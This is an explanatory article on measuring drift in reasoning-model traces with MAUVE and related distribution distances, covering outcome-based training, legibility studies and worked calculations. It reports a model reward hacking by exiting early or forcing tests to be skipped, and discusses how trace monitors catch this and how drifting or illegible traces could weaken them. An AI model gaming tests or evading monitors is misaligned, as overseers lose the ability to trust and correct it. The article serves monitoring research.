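# MAUVE and embedding-based distribution distances for detecting drift in model reasoning text

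## Comparing a collection of model text with a collection of human text

MAUVE is a score for how closely a collection of text from a language model resembles a collection of human text. Several other measures serve much the same purpose, including Fréchet-style distances and measures of precision and recall. All of them turn each text into a vector of numbers and compute how far apart the two sets of vectors are. Researchers developed the text versions mainly to compare text generators on fairly short passages of news, fiction and web writing. A newer possible use is to detect whether a model's reasoning text drifts away from human writing during training.

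### Reasoning traces and outcome-based reinforcement learning

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models that do this routinely as showing their working. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has already written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the trace, which serves as working memory.

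Developers build reasoning models largely with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final result without scoring the reasoning that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in detail the training run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers, checking them against known solutions in mathematics and test cases in programming. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that placed the reasoning between the right pair of tags. Training made responses that scored above the average for their question more likely, including their reasoning, and those that scored below it less likely. Neither reward depended on the wording of the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI left the wording unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the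 model could find. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The one remaining constraint was a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps in a run of 10,400. A penalty of this kind slows the model's movement between replacements but doesn't limit how far it moves over the whole run.

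This doesn't mean the wording must change. Models learn first from human text, which gives them what Korbak and colleagues call a natural language prior, a strong tendency to use the trace roughly as people use language. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that, for a model with that background, the traces most useful for reaching a right answer are probably in human language too, so reinforcement would strengthen them. The argument holds only as long as readable traces are the most useful ones. Korbak and colleagues see the danger in scale. In earlier training methods, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged, but outcome rewards don't depend on such data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, for example, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

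Overseers care about drift because they read traces to catch misbehavior. Baker and colleagues measured how much reading them helps. While OpenAI was training a reasoning model on programming tasks, the model found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work: it quit the program before all the tests had run, or it raised an error that made the test framework skip them. Both cheats left simple patterns in the code, so the researchers could count them independently. They prompted another model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating. GPT-4o caught 60 percent of these cheats when it saw only actions and outputs and 95 percent when it also saw the trace, though its precision fell from 81 to 77 percent.

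A monitor gets that benefit only if it can follow the trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists readable human language among five conditions for this kind of oversight. In the developer disclosures it collects, OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Wording may not be the cause in either case, since a model can also become harder to monitor because it needs its trace less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models scale, based on how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what it contains. Neither measure shows whether the text is still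 human-like, so that has to be measured separately.

The obvious approach is to grade the traces. Davies and Bearman propose a legibility score from 0 to 4, which a language model assigns after calibration against human ratings, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also prompts a capable model to do the grading. The main advantage of distances between collections is that they need no rubric, so they can detect changes that nobody thought to include in one. But they also detect changes that make a trace no harder to read. Human-likeness is a loose proxy for legibility and an even looser one for honesty, because a trace in perfect English can misstate how the model reached its answer.

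### Samples and distributions

Drift is a change over training that takes a model's traces further from human-written text. It can be a change in proportions, which can only be measured across many traces. For example, people write sentences like "Wait, that can't be right" when they work through a problem, so finding one in a trace doesn't prove drift. But if the share of traces containing such a sentence rises from half to nearly all, the collection has changed, though each trace may look as ordinary as before. DeepSeek-AI observed a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training.

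A probability distribution over texts assigns every possible text a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. This is close to a literal description of a language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. The distribution also depends on the prompts and on the decoding settings, which are the rules for picking a token from the model's probabilities. A comparison between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) therefore has to hold both fixed, or the effect of changing them will be mistaken for a change in the model.

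The distribution of human writing is an idealization, since nobody can look up the probability that a person would write a given proof. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that this distribution exists and that researchers can observe it only through texts drawn independently from it. A reference corpus, the human-written text that serves as the standard, is then a sample from the human distribution, and a batch of traces is a sample from the model's distribution.

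Reasoning traces can easily fail to be independent samples. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a batch of 512 responses contained 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Attempts at the same geometry problem share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so for many purposes the batch carries less information than 512 independent texts would. Two samples from the same source will also differ slightly by chance, so a measured gap is meaningful only when compared with the gap between two such samples.

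### KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Suppose each text either backtracks at least once or never backtracks. Half of the human texts backtrack, so the human distribution is P = (0.5, 0.5). In the model's traces, 70 percent do, so the model's distribution is Q = (0.7, 0.3).

A trace that backtracks is 1.4 times as probable under Q as under P, and one that doesn't is 0.6 times as probable. Either way a single trace is weak evidence about which distribution it came from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of this ratio:

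KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all kinds of text x. KL divergence measures how badly Q stands in for P, and it is zero only when the two are equal. In the example,

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

KL(Q‖P) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

The results differ because each direction averages over a different distribution. The second result, 0.082, is the average amount that each trace from the model adds to the log-odds that the source is Q rather than P. A single trace is therefore very weak evidence, but a hundred independent traces add about 8.2, which multiplies the odds by more than three thousand.

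DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training also used a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed. The penalty compared the model with a recent copy of itself, so it could stay small throughout training while the distance to human text grew.

The two directions of KL divergence correspond to two ways a model can fail to match people. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) calls them Type I and Type II errors. In a Type I error, the model writes what humans would not, such as the same sentence over and over, and KL(Q‖P) grows because Q gives weight to text that is rare under P. In a Type II error, the model fails to write what humans would, and KL(P‖Q) grows. Type I errors are more pressing for someone reading traces, since they would include private shorthand or a jumble of languages. A model that used only one human style of reasoning would commit a Type II error, even though each of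 its traces might still be clear.

If Q(x) is zero for any text x where P(x) is not, the ratio in the KL divergence has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite, however rare x is. This happens often with generated text because many decoding settings discard unlikely tokens, which makes it impossible for the model to write some plausible human passages. An infinite divergence can't be used to track change because it stays infinite whether the gap is growing or closing.

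The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture M = ½P + ½Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, M = (0.6, 0.4). The two KL terms are about 0.020 and 0.022, which average to 0.021. Since M is half P and half Q, neither P/M nor Q/M can exceed 2, so the result cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. In the table, P stays at (0.5, 0.5) while straight-through traces disappear from the model's output.

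| Model distribution Q | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.102 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.614 | 0.637 | 0.193 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |

The model's behavior hardly changes between the last two rows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence changes by about 0.02, while KL(P‖Q) goes from 1.6 to infinity. Averaging merges the two errors, however, so an overseer can't tell from the final number which of them has grown. MAUVE keeps more of that information by using many mixtures of P and Q instead of a single equal one.

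### From texts to vectors

Unlike the two-bin example, real text has no ready-made bins. Giving every distinct text its own bin would not work, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 10^47 different texts. Two samples of long texts would almost never share a text, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them would be at its maximum of 0.693 even if both came from the same author. We therefore need a way to treat similar texts as similar before computing the divergence.

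These comparisons rely on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a language model assigns to a piece of text. The numbers come from the model's internal state as it processes the text, and texts that share features the model has learned to represent get nearby vectors. Two versions of a proof that differ only in their variable names will normally have vectors close together, while those of a proof and a recipe will be far apart. In their 2022 tests, Pillutla and colleagues found that most language-model embeddings gave useful comparisons, whereas methods without embeddings missed trends known to be present. Relying on embeddings is also a weakness, because later steps cannot detect any feature of the text that does not affect the vectors.

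The whole procedure has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw human texts from the reference corpus and traces from one checkpoint. For web text and news, Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per setting, none longer than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could run to 32,768 tokens and, later in training, to 65,536, so good results on the short texts are only indirect evidence about traces.
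2. **Embed.** Pass every text through the same embedding model, which need not be the model under study. In the 2021 experiments it was usually GPT-2 Large.
3. **Summarize.** Reduce each set of vectors to something manageable, such as counts per cluster, a mean and a covariance, or the region that the vectors occupy.
4. **Compare.** Compute one or two numbers from the two summaries. Doing the same for successive checkpoints gives a series, in which drift should show up as a growing distance.

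Three families of measure differ mainly in the last two steps. MAUVE sorts the vectors of both collections into a shared set of clusters, which gives a histogram for each collection. It then computes a score between 0 and 1 from the divergences between the two histograms, where a higher score means the collections are closer. Fréchet-style distances summarize each collection by the mean and covariance of its vectors and measure the distance between the two summaries. The third family estimates the region that each collection occupies and reports precision, the share of model texts in the human region, and recall, the share of human texts in the model region.

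## How reasoning text has changed under reinforcement learning

A distance between collections of text helps an overseer only if it responds to the changes that training produces. Researchers have so far described changes that vary widely in size. One affects about one token in 180, while another makes whole traces denser without adding any strange words. Most of the evidence comes from finished models, so it shows the final wording but not how quickly the wording changed.

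### Mixed languages

The best-documented change is a switch of language partway through a trace, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's between English and Chinese, the two main languages of its base model. For R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style and trained the model on them first. They then added a new reward to the reinforcement learning, as they describe in *DeepSeek-R1*:

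language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 1,000-word trace that should be in English but contains 100 Chinese words would receive a language-consistency reward of 0.9. This reward scores the reasoning itself, so R1's training was no longer purely outcome-based, and R1's traces are poor evidence of the effect of outcome rewards alone.

The developers tested the language-consistency reward by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Published comparisons in which only the reward differs are rare, and this one shows a gradual decline, the pattern a drift monitor would have to track. The reward addresses only language mixing, so a trace that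 repeated a single English word would still receive the full reward.

How much a model mixes languages depends heavily on the prompt. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles in six languages to R1, smaller models trained on its outputs, and models from Alibaba and Google. They identified the language of each line and computed the entropy of the mix, which is zero when a trace stays in one language. R1 scored 0.02 on English prompts, 0.08 on Chinese ones and 0.48 on French ones. Mixing also increased with difficulty. On exam questions, the largest model trained on R1's outputs scored 0.11 in elementary mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Some of that increase may be detection error, because the language detector often fails on lines made up mostly of symbols, and harder mathematics probably has more of them. Still, a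 batch with more French prompts or harder problems will look more mixed even if the model hasn't changed.

Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to reason in Latin or Chinese script, accuracy rose by up to 110 percent. They also found that the scripts in a trace closely matched those in the model's internal representations. So when a prompt is in Hindi or Arabic, language mixing may be a partial move toward the languages the model handles best. That would count as drift against a Hindi reference corpus, but it would be little evidence of a private code.

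Mixing can also involve single foreign words in otherwise English text. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this in a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's system card for the model (2026), 0.55 percent of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a bilingual reader could follow the sentence.

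A detector that labels the language of whole lines counts a line of English with one Russian word as English, so it might barely register the change in GPT-5.3-Codex. A count of non-Latin tokens catches the Russian word but misses a French or Spanish one.

### Ordinary words, used oddly or too often

Vocabulary can drift through changes in how often a model uses ordinary words. DeepSeek-AI asked three experts for words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them in R1-Zero's output during training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The responses were also getting longer, and the developers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. Part of the increase may therefore reflect longer responses rather than a different style, so it would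 help to track the rate per thousand words alongside the count.

Some words in the reasoning text of OpenAI's model o3 changed meaning during reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or supervising the model rather than to anything in the task. GPT-5 similarly seems to use "Redwood", part of the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation.

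Shifts like these are hard to find. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the three terms, because a word like "scoreboard" looks normal until someone works out what it refers to. The grammar can also be odd, as in "They can inspect vantage of conversation", though in context this fairly clearly means that someone may be reading.

Other words, such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow", are much easier to find in o3's traces because the model uses them so often. Researchers find them by comparing how often each word occurs in traces and in general web text, then picking out the extreme outliers. In the earlier study that introduced this method, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as on the web. Such a multiple is a poor measure of how much of the text is affected. If a word occurred once in ten million words of web text, 60,000 times that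 rate would still be only six words in a thousand. A word can also be far more common than it is on the web without indicating drift, as "molecule" would be in a chemist's working notes.

### Jargon, shorthand and loops

Anthropic has described a change in reasoning text that has no telltale words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, the company judges Mythos 5's reasoning text somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. The card's summary doesn't quantify this, and neither that card nor the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, lists a readability score among its evaluations. Both cards cover how well the model can control what its trace contains. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at this, which the company considers weak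 evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That is a separate matter from how readable its traces are.

Whether dense text is a problem depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) focuses on settings where models pass reasoning to one another, for example when one model monitors another or learns from its traces. A specialist might easily read a page of abbreviations that a cheaper monitoring model can't follow.

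DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, was trained with a penalty for long traces and a reward for language consistency. Its traces start in fairly complete sentences, but in long ones it begins to drop verbs and the spaces after commas. In puzzles about events named after animals, it shortens "Dog" to "Dg". The length penalty probably doesn't explain these abbreviations, because they save few if any tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and writing out the words in one passage shortens it from 92 tokens to 89. The model seems to be imitating the way people take quick notes.

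Loops are a cruder change. In one case, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. Loops can fill much of one trace and be absent from the next, so an average over a large batch may hide them. Apollo also found that foreign words were more common in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning when it had degraded into repetition.

Decoding settings can produce much the same symptoms. DeepSeek-AI found that always picking the most probable token made long-reasoning models repeat themselves more and made their results vary a lot between checkpoints. During the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, too much randomness in sampling produced incoherent text, so the developers lowered the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, from 1 to 0.7.

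### A legibility study and a faulty server

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure the legibility of reasoning traces from 14 models. For R1, he used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed to make them harder. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, with higher scores for worse text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's outputs averaged about 3.3. Claude models were notably more legible. The worst traces mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, yet the final answers were coherent.

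Illegibility rose with question difficulty, and larger models tended to score worse on legibility than smaller ones trained the same way. Jose also tested whether the illegible text contributed to the answers. He cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which he took as a sign that the illegible text does contribute. But cutting a trace also shortens it, so some of the loss could come from having less reasoning of any kind.

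A later rerun cast doubt on the R1 result. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting R1 for the original experiment had set it up badly, and reran the code with a different host. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that the average score dropped to 2.28 and no trace scored above 5. Jose had reported 29 percent of traces above 7, although nostalgebraist counted about 20 percent at 7 or higher in the same data. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision is unlikely to explain the gap.

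R1 also did better on the new host. On the questions where the original traces had been least legible, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent on the new host. If the gibberish had been an efficient way of thinking, we would expect the legible version to do worse. The "token soup", nostalgebraist's term for a jumble of unrelated words and strings, looks much more like a server fault than something R1 learned in training.

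Jose accepted that bad setups had contaminated his results, and that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. He added that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to reasoning that was merely hard to follow. He still thinks illegible text may help a model reach an answer, even if legible text would help it more, and nostalgebraist's results don't rule that out. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were very weakly correlated overall. He suspects the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, but isn't sure. The 53 percent figure therefore deserves caution, and the R1 scores are no longer good evidence about training.

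The choice of host changed R1's average by two points even though the trained model stayed the same. An overseer comparing checkpoints to track drift therefore also has to keep the serving software fixed, or at least check for unexplained drops in accuracy.

### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning produces semantic drift, a gradual change in what a model uses words to mean, if developers do nothing to prevent it. They have debated this mostly in online posts and comments, often discussing the same few models.

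Those who think drift is the default argue that rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any odd phrase in the trace, and that nothing then trains the model to drop it. Meta's developers saw this while training CWM, a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and faded early in training, but it could come back later when some successful traces contained it. R1-Zero's mixed languages and o3's shifting vocabulary fit the same account.

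On this view, readable traces from a finished model prove little, because the developer may have made them readable. DeepSeek-AI clearly did this with R1. Anthropic, whose models write unusually plain traces, has disclosed that its reward graders sometimes saw the traces by accident during training. Most other developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

The other side sees o3 as the exception. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers mostly reason in close to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also found high legibility in several frontier models on hard benchmarks. Like Baker and colleagues, these researchers expect reinforcement to strengthen clear reasoning in models that start with it, and they attribute the strange cases to a bad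 starting point or a flawed setup. They can also point out that both sides now largely attribute the released o3's most notorious feature, long runs of words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", to the safety training that followed reinforcement learning for capabilities.

A small experiment also counts against the idea that training packs more meaning into each token. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning used less varied tokens in its traces than a version trained to follow instructions, with entropy about 0.7 bits lower. This is weak evidence, because text written for users contains a lot of purely stylistic variety. But it does suggest that drift could make traces less varied, as human ways of writing disappear, as well as introduce strange new text.

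The second group has the most trouble explaining DeepSeek-AI's test with the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the language reward, that model mixed languages more and more, even though it started from the same human-like examples as R1. But the test covers only one small model and one kind of change, and text that mixes languages is far from unreadable.

The first group has a different problem because its view fits almost any observation. They count unreadable traces as drift and readable ones as a sign that the developer intervened. To settle the question, someone would have to train a large model on outcome rewards alone, from a known starting point, and publish traces from many checkpoints. R1-Zero comes closest, but we mostly have a few word counts and a general description from it. I read the evidence as suggesting that, without countermeasures, modest changes in wording are common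 but severe illegibility is not.

 That leaves an overseer unable to assume either outcome for a new training run.

The table sorts the changes by how much text they affect and by whether they alter the topic, the wording or the form (sentence structure, length and repetition). None of them changes the topic. The table does not show whether an embedding-based distance would detect them.

| Kind of change | How much of the text it touches | What it changes |
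|---|---|---|
| Single foreign words in English text | 0.55% of reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.016% in GPT-5 | Wording |
| Longer switches of language | Whole lines, mostly when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese | Wording |
| Ordinary words used too often | Reflective words up five- to sevenfold in R1-Zero; "overshadow" at up to 60,000 times its web rate in o3 | Wording, and form where the words mark extra rounds of checking |
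| Ordinary words with new meanings | A handful of terms in o3, rare in early checkpoints | Wording, but only in what the words refer to |
| Dense jargon and shorthand | Potentially every sentence, and more of it late in long traces for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Wording and form |
| Repetitive loops | Long stretches of some traces, none of others | Form |

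## How MAUVE turns two text collections into one score

After building a histogram of clusters for each collection, MAUVE measures how far each histogram is from a series of mixtures of the two. It plots the results as a curve, and the score is the area under it. Because of how the score is calculated, equal changes in the text can change it by very different amounts.

### From texts to histograms

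MAUVE needs a few thousand texts in each collection. An embedding model processes each text, and its internal state at the last token becomes the text's vector. Pillutla and colleagues' software uses GPT-2 Large unless the user supplies other vectors. Its reference page, *Detailed API*, lists a default cut-off of 1,024 tokens per text.

The next step is quantization, which sorts the vectors into a fixed number of clusters. The usual method, k-means, starts with k cluster centers. It assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. MAUVE runs k-means on the human and model vectors together, so both collections use the same clusters and a group of unusual traces can form its own. If the centers came from human text alone, each unusual trace would join the nearest human cluster.

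The last step before computing a divergence is to count the texts from each collection in every cluster. With 5,000 texts in each collection, the software forms 500 clusters by default, so a cluster holds 20 texts on average. A cluster of 12 human texts and 8 model traces adds an entry of 12/5,000 = 0.0024 to the human histogram P and 8/5,000 = 0.0016 to the model histogram Q.

After clustering the texts, MAUVE uses only each collection's histogram of cluster counts. Two traces in the same cluster therefore count as identical, however differently they read. The distance between clusters is also ignored, so a trace that moves to a neighboring cluster changes the histogram as much as one that moves to the far side of the embedding space.

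### A curve made from mixtures

MAUVE compares both histograms with mixtures of the form

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the human histogram. For each λ, the software computes KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R). When λ is close to 0, the mixture is almost entirely model text, so KL(P‖R) is close to KL(P‖Q) and grows when the model fails to write what people write. When λ is close to 1, the mixture is almost entirely human text, and KL(Q‖R) grows when the model writes what people don't.

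The mixture keeps both terms finite for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, even when a cluster contains human text but no traces, which would make KL(P‖Q) infinite. R's share of each cluster is at least λ times the human share, so P/R can't exceed 1/λ and KL(P‖R) can't exceed ln(1/λ). By the same reasoning, KL(Q‖R) can't exceed ln(1/(1 − λ)).

If one histogram has a cluster that the other lacks, its divergence from R still grows without limit as the mixture approaches the other histogram. MAUVE therefore converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1:

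horizontal coordinate = exp(−c · KL(Q‖R))

vertical coordinate = exp(−c · KL(P‖R))

The scaling constant c is 5 by default. A divergence of zero becomes 1, and a very large one becomes almost 0.

Take the earlier example, in which half of the human texts and 70 percent of the traces backtrack, and suppose the clusters happen to separate backtracking texts exactly from the rest. Then P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.7, 0.3), and at λ = 1/2 the mixture is R = (0.6, 0.4). The divergences are

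KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

KL(Q‖R) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.0216

Multiplying by −5 and taking exponentials gives exp(−0.102) ≈ 0.903 for the human histogram and exp(−0.108) ≈ 0.898 for the model's. This is one point on the curve. Two more mixtures give two more points:

| λ | Mixture R | KL(P‖R) | KL(Q‖R) | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
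| 0.25 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.0472 | 0.0056 | 0.790 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.0204 | 0.0216 | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| 0.75 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.0050 | 0.0472 | 0.975 | 0.790 |

The area is found by adding the corner points (0, 1) and (1, 0), joining neighboring points with straight lines, and summing the strips underneath. For instance, the strip between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 is 0.075 wide and on average 0.846 high, so it contributes about 0.063. The four strips add up to 0.955, which is slightly too low because the curve bulges outward and the straight lines run below it. With a much finer grid, the area settles near 0.975. The software uses 25 points by default.

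### One score for two kinds of error

Swapping P and Q flips the curve across the diagonal but leaves the area under it unchanged. The score therefore can't show whether a model has stopped producing some kinds of human writing or started producing kinds that humans don't.

MAUVE is about 0.28 in both of the following cases. In the first, human reasoning divides evenly between two clusters and the model uses only one of them. In the second, all human reasoning lies in one cluster, but half the model's traces have moved to another cluster that contains no human text. An overseer might not mind the first model, because all its traces resemble something a person would write, but would find the second alarming.

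Contrastive search is a decoding method that picks each token deterministically from a handful of likely candidates. Pillutla and colleagues cite experiments by Su and Xu in which it scored lower on MAUVE than a rival method, although human evaluators preferred its text. The score was probably lower because contrastive search rarely produces the occasional surprising word found in human writing. Pillutla and colleagues recommend MAUVE when a model should match both the quality and the diversity of human text, and advise against it when only quality matters. Trace monitoring is closer to the case where only quality matters.

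Some of the lost information is easy to recover, because the software returns the whole curve and both histograms along with the score. In the first case above, the histograms would show a cluster with human text but no traces, and in the second, a cluster with traces but no human text. Reading examples from that cluster would be more informative than any summary number.

### The lowest possible score

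MAUVE can't reach zero. Suppose the two histograms have no cluster in common. Wherever P is positive, Q is zero, so R is simply λP and the ratio P/R is 1/λ. Hence KL(P‖R) = ln(1/λ), and the vertical coordinate is

exp(−5 ln(1/λ)) = λ⁵

In the same way, the horizontal coordinate is (1 − λ)⁵. The area under the curve is then

∫₀¹ λ⁵ · 5(1 − λ)⁴ dλ = 5 · (5! · 4!) / 10! = 1/252 ≈ 0.004

No pair of histograms can score lower, because these divergences equal their upper limits, ln(1/λ) and ln(1/(1 − λ)), at every λ. Any overlap between the histograms moves the curve outward and increases the area under it.

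The floor matters because some real scores come close to it. When GPT-2 Small always picked the most probable next token, its text scored 0.008. If that text had become less like human writing, the score could have dropped by only 0.004 more. Reasoning traces might also start near the floor. If the human reference consists of polished textbook solutions and the traces consist of rough working, the two could share few clusters before training begins, and the score would have little room to fall if the traces drifted further.

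### The scaling constant and two other summaries

The floor depends on c. For a whole number c, the same integral gives (c!)²/(2c)!, which is 1/2 for c = 1, 1/6 for c = 2 and about 0.000005 for c = 10. A score of 0.5 therefore means no overlap when c = 1, but quite a lot of overlap when c = 10.

Pillutla and colleagues state that c changes MAUVE's values but not the order in which it ranks models. The order is certain to stay the same only when one model's curve lies entirely above the other's. If the curves cross, changing c can reverse a close ranking, because a small c gives weight to the whole region under the original divergence curve, while a very large c gives most of the weight to the point where the sum of the two divergences is smallest. It is therefore safest to use the same c for every checkpoint in a series.

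Two other summaries of the same divergences need no scaling constant. The midpoint summary uses only λ = 1/2 and averages the two divergences there, which makes it the Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.021 in the backtracking example. The frontier integral averages over all the mixtures:

FI = 2 ∫₀¹ [λ KL(P‖R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R)] dλ

It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms with no overlap, so unlike MAUVE it rises as the collections move apart. For histograms the integral has an exact solution, which removes the need for a grid:

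FI = 1 − Σ pq ln(p/q) / (p − q)

Here p and q are the human and model shares of a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters. A cluster with equal shares contributes p, and a cluster with no text from one side contributes zero. The backtracking example gives 0.028.

The differences between the summaries are easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose the histograms match exactly on part of their mass, and the rest of their mass is in clusters they don't share.

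| Mass on which the histograms agree | MAUVE, c = 5 | MAUVE, c = 1 | Frontier integral | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.2 | 0.139 |
| 60% | 0.167 | 0.845 | 0.4 | 0.277 |
| 40% | 0.050 | 0.725 | 0.6 | 0.416 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.607 | 0.8 | 0.555 |
| 0% | 0.004 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.693 |

Agreement falls by the same amount from each row to the next. The frontier integral and the midpoint rise in equal steps, but MAUVE with c = 5 falls by 0.5 in the first step and 0.01 in the last. If traces moved away from human text at a constant rate, a plot of MAUVE would fall steeply and then level off, and someone might wrongly conclude that the drift had stopped.

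MAUVE also barely responds to small changes at the very top of its scale, which the table is too coarse to show. Suppose 1% of traces fall into clusters without human text and the rest match the human histogram perfectly. The score is then about 0.999. At 5%, it is about 0.975, so five times as many of these traces lower the score roughly twenty times as much. The frontier integral rises from 0.005 to 0.025, in proportion to the change. It is therefore the more natural choice for detecting the start of a rare change, but only if its response exceeds the noise.

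### The tests on GPT-2 text

Pillutla and colleagues originally validated MAUVE in 2021 using GPT-2, a family of four models that were then two years old. They gave a model the first 35 tokens of each of 5,000 web articles and compared its continuations with the human ones to test whether MAUVE would reproduce differences that earlier research had established.

One such difference was the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and tends to repeat the same text in a loop. Ancestral sampling draws from the model's full distribution, including many unlikely tokens whose probabilities are poorly estimated. Nucleus sampling excludes those tokens by drawing only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. For the largest GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with ancestral sampling and 0.94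 with nucleus sampling, which is the expected order. MAUVE also fell as continuations became longer, as expected, since GPT-2 tends to drift off topic.

The researchers then compared MAUVE with human opinion. They used eight settings, pairing each of the four model sizes with ancestral sampling and with nucleus sampling, and added human text as a ninth. The 214 crowd workers saw two continuations of the same prompt at a time, each at most 256 tokens long, and judged which was more human-like, which was more interesting and which was more sensible. Each of the 36 pairs of settings received 90 ratings. The researchers ranked the settings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each setting a strength that predicts how often raters will prefer it to another.

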